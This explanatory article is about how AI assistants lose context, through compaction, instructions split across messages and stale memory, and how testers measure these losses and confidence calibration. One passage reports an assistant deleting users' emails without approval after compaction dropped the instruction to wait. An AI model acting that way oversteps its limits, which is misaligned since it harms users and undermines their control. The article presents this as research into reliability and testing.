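Suppose the assistant cites only studies of teenagers in 40% of replies without being asked, in 90% when the instruction to do so appears after the summary, and in 55% after ordinary compaction. Effective retention is (55 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40), or 30%. The 55% figure alone would make the product look much better at retaining the instruction than it is.

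In another experiment, the researchers told an assistant to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13. In those 13 sessions the instruction was in the assistant's context, so a better summary alone would not have prevented the deletions.

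Less context is lost in real sessions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 user requirements in 44 coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, summaries had lost about one rule at the first compaction and about two by the tenth. The loss is permanent because each new summary is based on the previous one. An operator who tracks only completed tasks could miss this loss, since the newer models' task scores barely changed when compaction happened more often.

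The test should therefore include prohibitions that the assistant has a chance to break, as well as facts. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested Claude on 2,000 drug facts after compaction had shrunk them to about a thirty-seventh of their length. Claude answered 40% of the questions correctly and said that the information for the other 60% was gone. A direct question lets a model notice that a fact is missing, but nothing prompts it to notice that it has lost an instruction such as "don't delete anything".

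Tests for context loss need separate questions that check recall of exact wording. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) compares a compacted memory with a search of the full transcript. The compacted memory scored 9.6 points higher on questions whose answers needed only a word or two of the original wording, but 3.1 points lower on those that needed more than eight words.

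### Splitting one instruction across several messages

The best-known experiment on the other two causes is *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), first released in 2025 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The researchers split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces called shards. One instruction is an arithmetic problem about a man who buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages.

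A language model proposed the pieces and reworded them to sound like conversation. The researchers discarded instructions that scored much worse after this rewording, then reviewed the rest by hand. In the experiment, another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing the one that best fit the conversation. The researchers did not tell the assistant that more information was coming.

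The main experiment compared three conditions:

- Full: the original instruction in one message.
- Concat: all the reworded pieces as a list in one message.
- Sharded: the same pieces spread over several messages.

Concat is the control for rewording. If splitting an instruction had lost information, scores would fall in Concat too. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 show the pattern, on a scale from 0 to 100:

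| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Choose commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve a maths word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of model, instruction and condition, more than 200,000 in total across 15 models. On average, Sharded scores were 39% below Full scores, while Concat scores were only 5% below. The Concat gap is small partly because the researchers had already discarded instructions that did badly as a list. But that selection also makes the comparison fairer, since the remaining pieces contain enough information to do the task.

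The models did worse on the split version even though the scoring favoured it. They could answer after every message, and only their best answer counted. Length can't explain the drop either, because most of the tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens and the models had all the information available.

Context loss does not affect every task. GPT-4o translated a document no worse when it received two sentences at a time than when it received the whole text at once. Each message added sentences to translate but did not change the earlier ones. The problem is therefore likely to occur mainly in tasks where a new detail can change the whole answer, such as planning a trip or drafting a contract.

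The transcripts suggest both causes, early guesses and overlooked text. On the Python and maths tasks, models that first tried to answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and may arise partly because some problems both prompt early answers and are harder. Answers also grew longer with each attempt, apparently because models kept parts based on earlier guesses. In the summaries, after eight messages, 20% of citations were to documents from the last message, compared with 8% for the second message and 8% for the third.

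Another condition gives stronger evidence that a model's old replies hurt its later answers. After a split conversation, the simulated user told GPT-4o that its answers were wrong and repeated every requirement in a list. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it was 90.9 when the model received nearly the same list at the start of a new conversation.

### Aptitude and unreliability

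An average score of 60 can mean that a model always fails certain tasks or that it sometimes fails nearly all of them. Laban and colleagues tell these cases apart by running each instruction ten times. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what the model achieves on a good run. They define unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between a good run and a bad one.

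Here are invented scores for one instruction, sorted from lowest to highest:

| Condition | Scores in ten runs | Average | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70, 70, 80, 85, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95 | 86 | 70 | 95 |
| Sharded | 25, 25, 35, 40, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80 | 54 | 25 | 80 |

In Full, aptitude is 95 and unreliability is 95 − 70 = 25. In Sharded, aptitude is 80 and unreliability is 80 − 25 = 55. Aptitude falls by 16% (15 ÷ 95) and unreliability rises by 120% (30 ÷ 25), because scores drop much more in the bad runs (from 70 to 25) than in the good ones (from 95 to 80).

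The real results were similar. Across the 15 models, average aptitude fell from about 76 to 65 on a 100-point scale, a drop given as 15% in the paper's headline figure and 16% in its text. Unreliability rose from 23.5 points to 49.9, an increase of 112%. Both percentage changes are relative to the starting values.

The measure is cruder for tasks scored only as right or wrong. If a model gets an instruction right in six runs out of ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th is 0, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Eight correct runs out of ten would give the same result. For these tasks, an operator needs to average over many instructions and also report the success rate.

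Low aptitude suggests that the model can't do the task, so the operator should try a stronger one. High unreliability means that the model can do the task but often doesn't, so a user who starts again may well get a good answer. High unreliability also makes a single test run close to useless. With the invented Sharded scores, the product could score 80 on one run and 25 on the next.

Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't solve this. With both the assistant and the simulated user on the most predictable setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points in Full but stayed at about 30 in Sharded. Replies can still differ slightly on that setting, and a small difference early on can change the rest of the conversation.

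### Results on newer models

All 15 of those models are now old, and in February 2026 Laban's team reported results for models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The headline presents 33% as a maximum, but the article compares it with the original average of 39%, so it is probably an average too. The improvement may be smaller than six points, because the article describes the new drop as the difference between Concat and Sharded, and the original drop was about 36% on that basis.

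*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for five models on the same six kinds of task. From Full to Sharded, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These losses are in points, not percentages of the starting score, and are not comparable with the 2025 results, in which GPT-4o lost 28 points. Within this study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost less than the older GPT-4o but still lost a good deal. Grok 4.5 had the highest Full score but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on complete instructions is a poor guide to how it handles a conversation.

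The same study ran the "Acknowledged" test on 2,973 conversations. Replacing the assistant's earlier replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, but it had large effects in both directions. On tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded, while 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed. The replacement helped most with choosing commands and made results worse in programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code worth keeping.

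Some of the rescued conversations might have succeeded on a second try anyway. To check this, the researchers took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and compared replacing its earlier replies with only regenerating the final reply from the unchanged history. Replacing the earlier replies raised scores by 36 points more, so the model's own earlier words were a large part of the problem, at least in these conversations. The researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong, so the difference is weak evidence about conversations in general.

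*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found, with several retrieval methods, that giving the assistant a search tool doesn't remove the drop. Splitting a question across messages also changes what the search finds. If a student's last message is "and only since 2015", a product that searches for those words will find nothing useful, even though the model has the full conversation. An operator testing a product with search should log the search query as well as the reply.

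### Whether the user's unclear intent is to blame

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that these results don't show a lack of ability. They split success into working out what the user wants and then doing it. In simplified form:

chance of success = chance of understanding the request × chance of carrying it out

Suppose a model correctly interprets 60% of split conversations and carries out 95% of the requests it interprets correctly. It will succeed in 57% of the conversations, and getting better at the task itself can add at most three percentage points. The paper argues that users leave so much unsaid that a model has to fall back on what an average user would want, and that a larger model will only make the same guess more confidently.

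Their experiments show that newer models still have the problem. Over four tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 91.1 to 48.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 94.7 to 60.8. They also tested whether forgetting was the cause. A memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier messages raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. When another model first rewrote the whole conversation as one complete request, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 73.9 and GPT-5.2's to 72.6.

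The Concat condition is the obvious check on this argument, but Liu and colleagues did not run it. In the original experiment, models given the same pieces in one message kept 95% of their performance. In a split conversation, the assistant lacks some of those pieces at the start, when it has to guess or ask, but it has all of them by the last message.

Concat doesn't settle the whole dispute, however, because sending the pieces separately creates an ambiguity that a single message doesn't have. A list in one message is plainly one request. In a conversation, "He spent $50,000 on repairs" could add a detail, correct the last answer or imply that the last answer was fine. The simulated users rarely objected to a wrong guess, and an assistant might reasonably take their silence for agreement.

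The rewriting result supports both sides. It suggests that much of the performance is lost in interpreting the request, as the objection predicts. But the rewriter was also a language model working from the same conversation, so if it could recover the request, the assistant's failure to do so is a weakness in the assistant. However, the rewriter followed rules drawn from five examples per task, each pairing a failed conversation with the correct full request, so some of its success may come from learning how this particular test works.

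The models in the original study kept about 60% of their performance, with a range of 50% to 66%. The paper mistakenly reports that they all lost about 60%, and counts this constant loss among its evidence that ability doesn't matter.

The objection is therefore right about the early messages but mostly wrong about the last one. An operator can apply this by running Concat on the product's own failed conversations. If a request still fails as a single message, it needs a clarifying question or a better model. If it succeeds, the request was clear enough and the product should have handled it in the original conversation.

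### What long-context scores measure

Companies often publish results from a different kind of test as evidence that a model can handle long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution) with eight hidden items, or "needles". The model receives a very long invented conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. Eight of the requests are identical, for example for a poem about tapirs, and each gets a different poem. At the end, the user asks for one of the eight poems by number, such as the sixth, and the model has to reproduce it. The score measures how closely its text matches the original.

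Retrieval from long conversations has improved very quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% in the longer range. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored only 36.6%, according to the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026).

The test is harder than finding one odd sentence in a long document, because the model has to tell eight similar items apart and count them. A low score is a good reason not to trust a model to handle a long history. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5 kept 94% of its correct answers when about 80,000 tokens separated the evidence from the question, while several smaller open models lost far more of theirs. An operator who uses a small model should still run retrieval tests.

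A high MRCR score is weak evidence that a model can follow a user whose requirements change. The final question in MRCR identifies exactly which text to find, and the model only has to copy it. In an ordinary conversation, the user doesn't point to the relevant message, and a later message may cancel part of an earlier one, whereas no poem in MRCR alters an earlier poem. The models in the original Sharded experiment failed at lengths under 20,000 tokens, where finding the text was not the difficulty.

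OpenAI treats the two abilities separately in its announcement. It says earlier models sometimes mistook a message sent mid-task for a new goal and lost the original request or its constraints. It says GPT-6 Astra handles such messages better, but gives no score.

An operator can test for context loss with a short conversation. A student asks for studies since 2015, then says that her teacher has changed the limit to 2018, and later that one of the studies can be about university students. She then asks for a list of five studies. The test should score the list against the requirements as they stand at the end, because a model could correctly answer "2015" to a retrieval question such as "What limit did I give first?" and still apply the wrong limit to the list. The changes should come at different points in different conversations.

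### Carrying old context into a new topic

An assistant can also use earlier text when it shouldn't. If the student finishes her essay and asks for a book about sleep for her grandmother, the rule about teenagers no longer applies. An assistant that still follows it will recommend a book for the wrong reader, and the student may not see why.

In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) built test conversations by joining the openings of unrelated ones, so they knew exactly where the topic changed. After each user message, the model had to label it as a new topic or a continuation and list the earlier messages that still mattered. At a change of topic the correct list is empty, so the over-carry rate is the share of topic changes at which the model listed any earlier messages.

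| Model | Over-carry rate, factual questions | Over-carry rate, personal chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.6% | 10.9% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.6% | 100% |

Personal chat was harder for all five, probably because its topics have no clear boundaries. An opening phrase that signalled the change reduced o3's rate from 30.9% to 17.6%. Most models also recognised changes less reliably the later they came, so testing only short conversations will make a product look better than it is.

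These models are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The test also has a model label messages instead of answering the user. A model might list an old message as relevant but not use it in its reply, or use one it didn't list. An operator should therefore check whether the reply itself reflects the earlier condition.

Some conditions should still apply after the topic changes. A user who mentions a nut allergy while planning dinner will want the assistant to remember it when the conversation turns to birthday cakes. A fair test set needs conversations where conditions should lapse and others where they should persist, with a separate score for each. Otherwise an assistant can score well by forgetting conditions. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an over-carry rate of 0.2% on the factual questions, yet it was among the worst at recognising when the topic had changed.

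## Keeping earlier context available

If the assistant has lost the student's rule about teenagers, she can type it again. A product can also do this for her in several ways. The table lists the repairs roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most.

| Repair | What goes in | What the assistant receives | Cause of context loss it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate everything in a new chat | The user's requirements | One complete message and no history | Early wrong assumption, overlooked text |
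| Repeat or recap the requirements | A list of requirements so far | The whole history plus the list | Overlooked text |
| Condense the history | Several past exchanges | One shorter exchange in their place | Text cut from the window, early wrong assumption |
| Rewrite the request | The whole conversation | One complete request written by another model | Early wrong assumption |
| Keep notes and searchable history | Notes and the saved transcript | The notes, plus any old text it looks up | Text cut from the window, detail lost in compaction |
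| Remember facts across chats | Past conversations | A selection of remembered facts | Information the user gave in another chat |

### Starting again with one message

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one, with all their requirements in a single message. The user can ask the assistant to consolidate everything she has told it, then paste the result into the new chat. This requires almost nothing from the operator and keeps the assistant's earlier wrong guesses out of the new chat.

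Putting all the requirements in one message matters. The researchers split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points when the whole instruction was in one message and 49 points when it was split across two. These were complicated instructions, so splitting may affect simpler requests less. But a user who restates half her requirements and adds the rest a minute later has probably lost much of the benefit of restating them.

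The new message can introduce mistakes. The student may forget a requirement, or the assistant may list one of its own guesses as something she asked for. If the product has already compacted the conversation, the assistant can consolidate only what is in the summary. She should read the list before sending it and paste in any draft she still wants to use.

### Repeating the requirements for the user

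A product can restate the requirements itself. Besides the corrective recap at the end of a split conversation, Laban and colleagues tested repeating all the earlier requirements in each new message.

Repetition raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3 and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.4 to 61.8. That recovers 18% and 31% of what the models lost by not receiving the full instruction at once. The paper reports a gain of 15% to 20%, which matches only the GPT-4o result. Recap recovered 52% and 44%, but in a real product the last message isn't known in advance, and the earlier answers usually aren't known to be wrong. A product could recap before a step that looks final, such as writing the finished document, though the experiment didn't test that.

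Both methods leave the old replies in the window, which may be why neither works nearly as well as a fresh start. They also add text. If a user gives six requirements one at a time and every repetition stays in the history, the history contains 21 statements of requirements (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) instead of six. Attaching the list only to the newest message avoids this.

Repeating requirements can also lead a model to act on ones that no longer apply. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MT-OSC* that in conversations made up of separate tasks, models given repeated requirements often answer the old requests again. The product needs to remove a requirement from the list when the user changes or finishes with it, but a model can misjudge when that has happened.

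### Condensing the history

Singh and colleagues at Oracle designed MT-OSC to shorten the conversation before it fills the context window. After four exchanges, a language model called the Condenser rewrites them as a single exchange. It does this in the background during the fifth exchange, which stays in its original form. From the sixth exchange, the assistant reads the condensed version in place of the first four. The process repeats as the conversation grows.

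The Condenser's prompt includes worked examples that explain when and why to keep the user's exact words, merge several messages or drop one. A simple rule prevents condensing when the assistant's replies keep using the same words and the user has supplied more than 1,000 tokens over the four exchanges, because the conversation then probably depends on details that a shorter version would lose.

The main test used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as both assistant and Condenser. These are the results for the tasks scored by accuracy:

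| Task | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, MT-OSC | Average history, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose commands for other software | 81.1% | 86.8% | 165 → 124 |
| Solve a maths word problem | 83.5% | 84.8% | 1,260 → 354 |
| Write a Python function | 74.7% | 77.3% | 539 → 272 |
| Write a database query | 77.0% | 79.4% | 105 → 104 |
| Recall earlier parts of the conversation | 94.2% | 92.2% | 1,258 → 562 |

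The text was 72% shorter for the maths problems, but the gain in accuracy is much less certain. The database score rose by about 2.5 points even though the history hardly got shorter, so a change of that size may be mostly chance. Over all ten datasets, the difference in scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). On another dataset, in which the user keeps asking for more content on the same subject, quality ratings fell from 8.6 to 7.9 out of 10.

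Singh and colleagues also report higher average accuracy for all 13 models tested, including a 3.3% gain for GPT-5. The models were tested on the same conversations, so this is weaker evidence than 13 independent confirmations. MT-OSC looks like a good way to reduce the amount of text with little loss of accuracy, and it may modestly help models recover from early wrong guesses.

Without the rule against condensing everything, the score for describing tables fell from 0.18 to 0.09 and the score for summarising documents with citations fell from 0.13 to 0.08. Replacing the worked examples with an ordinary request for a summary also lowered scores, and the summaries often left out important instructions from the user. Liu and colleagues got similarly poor results from plain summaries in their test with GPT-4o-mini. The average score rose by only about one point, and the score on database queries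 fell from 52.5 to 44.9.

The MT-OSC conversations had at most 12 user messages, mostly on one topic and without tools. They don't show what happens when a product condenses a conversation's history, then condenses the result again, dozens of times over.

### Having another model rewrite the request

The rewriting model that Liu and colleagues tested, which they call the mediator, writes a complete request in the user's voice. The assistant answers that request without receiving the original conversation.

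Another model wrote the mediator's rules from the pairs of failed conversations and full requests. One rule is to treat a solution as unsatisfactory unless the user has explicitly approved it. Giving the mediator the raw examples instead of the rules worked about as well but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

The next table compares this design with repetition and recap. The last column shows what share of the loss from splitting an instruction each method recovered.

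| Repair | Model | Split conversation | With the repair | Full instruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 86.8 | 31% |
| Repetition | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 | 18% |
| Recap | GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 86.8 | 44% |
| Recap | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 | 52% |
| Mediator | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |
| Mediator | GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 57% |
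| Mediator | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 | 62% |

The mediator recovered the most, but the two studies are not fully comparable because Liu and colleagues revealed the pieces in a logical order and drew their rules from the same kinds of task as the test. The gains also varied by task. GPT-5.2 went from 35.6 to 76.2 at choosing commands but only from 69.6 to 80.6 at maths.

It would be cheaper to first try collecting the user's own messages into a list and starting a new conversation with it, without using a model to rewrite them. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini all the pieces as one list in a new conversation, it scored 84.4, well above the mediator's 73.9. Real messages are less tidy than those prepared pieces, though, and many, such as "Yes, the second one", make sense only beside the reply they answer.

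The mediator can fail on the same message. One of its published rules, apparently drawn from maths problems, is to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. If the student writes "use the second study you found", a mediator following that rule can't identify the study. It can also drop or invent a requirement, and she would see only a confident answer to a request she never made. Showing her the rewritten request would let her catch this, but it would give her one more thing to read. The operator also pays for an extra model call, and the user waits for it.

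### Notes and searchable history

A long coding session can fill many context windows, so each summary may have to preserve details from more than one of them. Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, compacts the history automatically once it reaches a set number of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, one developer's notes on the software, says this leaves a summary followed by all the user's messages. If that is right, the user's requests are fairly safe, and the details most at risk are those the assistant discovered while working.

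When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said it had changed how the system handles earlier context because compaction loses detail. Each summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves, and repeated summaries compress the same material again. Astra can now keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next. Earlier windows also stay searchable, so it can find a requirement or test result that is missing from the notes.

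*Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how Codex keeps the active text within a token budget, saves notes and history outside it, and can open a new window that continues from them. The feature was experimental and off by default at launch, although OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The announcement gives no measurement of how much less the assistant forgets.

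Using both notes and search is sensible because they fail in different ways. Notes preserve the gist but can leave out exact wording, which a search of the transcript can recover. But search helps only if the assistant realises it should look, and an assistant that has lost a prohibition from its context has no reason to look for it. Search can also return a requirement that the user later cancelled, so each result should include its date and some of the conversation that followed.

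Another Codex feature carries facts between sessions. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep required guidance in a file or in documentation, and to treat memories only as a helpful addition. The same advice applies here, so rules that must always apply belong in text that the product loads every time.

### Remembering facts across chats

Memory between chats saves users from repeating themselves, but the saved facts have more time to go out of date. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, mostly saved a fact when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip, and did not update saved facts automatically. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's admission that these facts could contradict each other, with one recording that the user was training for a marathon and another that the user had sprained an ankle.

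In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version of a background process it calls dreaming, which combines information from many conversations and revises it as time passes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a note that the user is going to Singapore in July, which later becomes a note that the user went there. Without that change, ChatGPT might suggest restaurants in Singapore when the user asks for takeaway food after flying home. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, and say which topics it should avoid.

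OpenAI tests whether memory carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current, and reports improvements. Independent researchers have built harder tests of the last of these. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which something the user says later makes an earlier memory wrong without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day says months later that they have broken a leg. The test hides the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and then asks three kinds of question:

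- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The first question is directly about the old fact, the second assumes it is still true, and the third mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Systems often found the newer information but failed to act on it, and they often accepted an outdated assumption in the question.

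A language model wrote the conflicts to be hard to spot, so the 55.2% is not an error rate for everyday use. People could disagree about some of the conflicts. One scenario expects the assistant to conclude that a user has left Portland because they found a desert scorpion in their boot, but that could equally happen on holiday. The tested models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest. Still, the broken-leg case is a fair test, and an operator can write similar cases from its own users' lives.

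Outdated memory can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports an experiment in which facts changed after an assistant had stored them. An assistant with no memory scored 0.31, while one that only added new memories and one that let the latest entry overwrite earlier ones both scored 0.21. Because this was a "full reversal" test, it probably shows close to the worst case, but the result is a good reason to include a version with memory switched off in any comparison.

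An assistant can also misapply a correct memory. The error types in *DyadMem* (2026) include confusing timelines, wrongly extending a rule to neighbouring cases, and substituting one person or thing for another. If ChatGPT remembers the student's rule about teenagers, it could apply the rule to her next essay, which is about retirement. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, which reduces this risk, but she then has to repeat in each project any rule that should apply everywhere.

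Citing OpenAI's help pages, Rojas (2026) reports in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that a memory summary built from a deleted chat can survive for another 30 days. A tester should therefore delete a fact, then ask a question that would bring it up, both immediately and a month later.

The grader in *PACMI* (2026) judges separately whether an answer is correct, whether it treats an outdated memory as current, and whether it corrects a false assumption in the question. Mentioning an old fact as history doesn't count as an error. Without that exception, an assistant asked "How did I use to get to work?" would lose marks for the right answer.

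### Recovering one lost requirement

Suppose the student has given six requirements for her essay during a long conversation:

1. Use only studies of teenagers.
2. Use only studies published since 2015.
3. Give the sample size of each study.
4. Use British spelling.
5. Stay under 1,200 words.
6. Leave the introduction alone, because the teacher has already approved it.

The window fills and the product compacts the conversation. The summary keeps the first five and loses the sixth. She then writes, "Make the whole essay flow better", and the assistant rewrites her introduction. Each repair would have a different chance of preventing this:

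| Repair | Does the sixth requirement come back? |
|---|---|
| She restates everything in a new chat | Only if she remembers it. A list consolidated from the compacted chat has five items |
| The product repeats the requirements | Yes, if it saved the list before compaction |
| The product condenses the history again | No, because the text is already gone |
| Another model rewrites the request | Yes if it reads the saved transcript, no if it reads the compacted version |
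| The assistant has notes and searchable history | Yes if the notes include it. Otherwise the assistant has to think of searching for it |
| Memory carries facts across chats | Perhaps, but it may then protect the introduction of her next essay too |

The most dependable fix here is for the product to keep a list of her requirements outside the conversation, update it whenever she adds or changes one, and include it after the summary in every request. The list needs to quote her exact words for the sixth item, because a paraphrase like "be careful with the introduction" would permit edits she had ruled out.

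A tester could notice the loss before any user does by comparing the summary with the six requirements. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) tells its grader to count an omission as an error if a later assistant would probably go wrong without the missing information. By that definition, a summary may drop small talk but not the sixth requirement. The grader checks separately for corrupted facts, such as 2015 turning into 2005, and for invented facts.

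The tester then has to check behaviour, using a request that tempts the assistant to break the rule, such as "Make the whole essay flow better". Software can compare the introduction before and after, with no need for an LLM grader. Here are invented results from 20 runs of each version:

| Version | Introduction unchanged |
|---|---|
| She never gives the requirement | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| She gives it before compaction | 5 of 20 (25%) |
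| She gives it before compaction, and the product adds its saved list | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| The tester adds it by hand after the summary | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Ordinary compaction keeps 7% of the requirement's effect under the effective-retention formula, (25 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20). The saved list raises this to 93%, (85 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20). A tester who checked only the essay's word count, spelling and sources would have passed both versions.

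Even with the requirement visible, the assistant changed the introduction in two of 20 runs. If the introduction must not change, the product should lock it. The tester should also run a conversation in which the student says the teacher now wants a new introduction, to check that the old rule is removed from the saved list.

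## Measuring overconfidence

A single reply can't show whether an assistant is overconfident. The unhedged "2014" that the student received might be the assistant's only error in a hundred answers. To measure overconfidence, an operator must ask many questions with known answers, grade each reply, and record a number for how confident the assistant was in it.

### Getting a number for confidence

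The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it in the prompt, either as a probability or as a choice from a list of phrases. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1, which makes "high" 83%. Another tester could reasonably put "high" at 75%. Stated probabilities are also less precise than they look. On one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

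An operator can also read confidence from the token probabilities that the model computes as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the operator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Alternatively, the operator can ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and read the probability of the word "true". Some companies don't release these probabilities. The probabilities are also misleading when a model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next answer token is almost certain to be C, even if the reasoning was poor. In free text, an answer can be worded in several ways, such as "2014" and "in autumn 2014", and each wording has a separate probability.

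The remaining method is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten replies give 2014, the confidence in that answer is 70%. This works with any product, but it takes ten queries instead of one and misses errors that the model makes every time. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which studies assistants that carry out multi-step tasks, found that both stated confidence and repeated sampling gave near-maximal confidence to failed attempts.

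Stated confidence and token probabilities can give different results for the same model. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages were worse calibrated than the probability of "true" for all six of their chat models. But Michael and colleagues had models divide their confidence among all the options at once, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option separately, so a model could rate several incompatible answers as likely. An operator comparing two versions of a product should use the same method and wording for both.

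Users don't see any of these numbers. A model might report 40% confidence in a claim when a tester asks, yet state the same claim without a hedge in an ordinary chat, as in "The Norwick schools switched in 2014." Confident wording makes people trust an answer more, so the operator should also have a grader rate how certain the ordinary replies sound.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Here are ten invented answers, with the confidence the assistant stated for each:

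| Answers | Stated confidence | Result | Squared error for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 90% | Right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 90% | Wrong | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 6 and 7 | 60% | Right | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 8 to 10 | 60% | Wrong | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 1.08 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, usually ten bands of ten percentage points, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

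The assistant got four of the five answers it gave with 90% confidence right, which is 80% and a gap of 10 points. It got two of the five it gave with 60% confidence right, which is 40% and a gap of 20 points. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points.

The direction of a gap doesn't affect the calibration error. To see whether the assistant is too confident or too cautious, the tester subtracts overall accuracy from average confidence, which here gives 75% − 60% = 15 points of overconfidence. This equals the calibration error because both groups were overconfident. If one group had been too cautious, the gaps would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in the calibration error.

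The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The squared errors in the table add up to 2.25, so the score is 2.25 ÷ 10 = 0.225. A lower score is better, and an assistant that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

Ten answers are enough to show the calculation but too few to judge whether an assistant is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated assistant that gives five answers at 90% confidence will still get at least one wrong 41% of the time. A reliable test needs hundreds of answers, with enough in each confidence group to make the gaps between confidence and accuracy meaningful.

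### Good calibration can be useless

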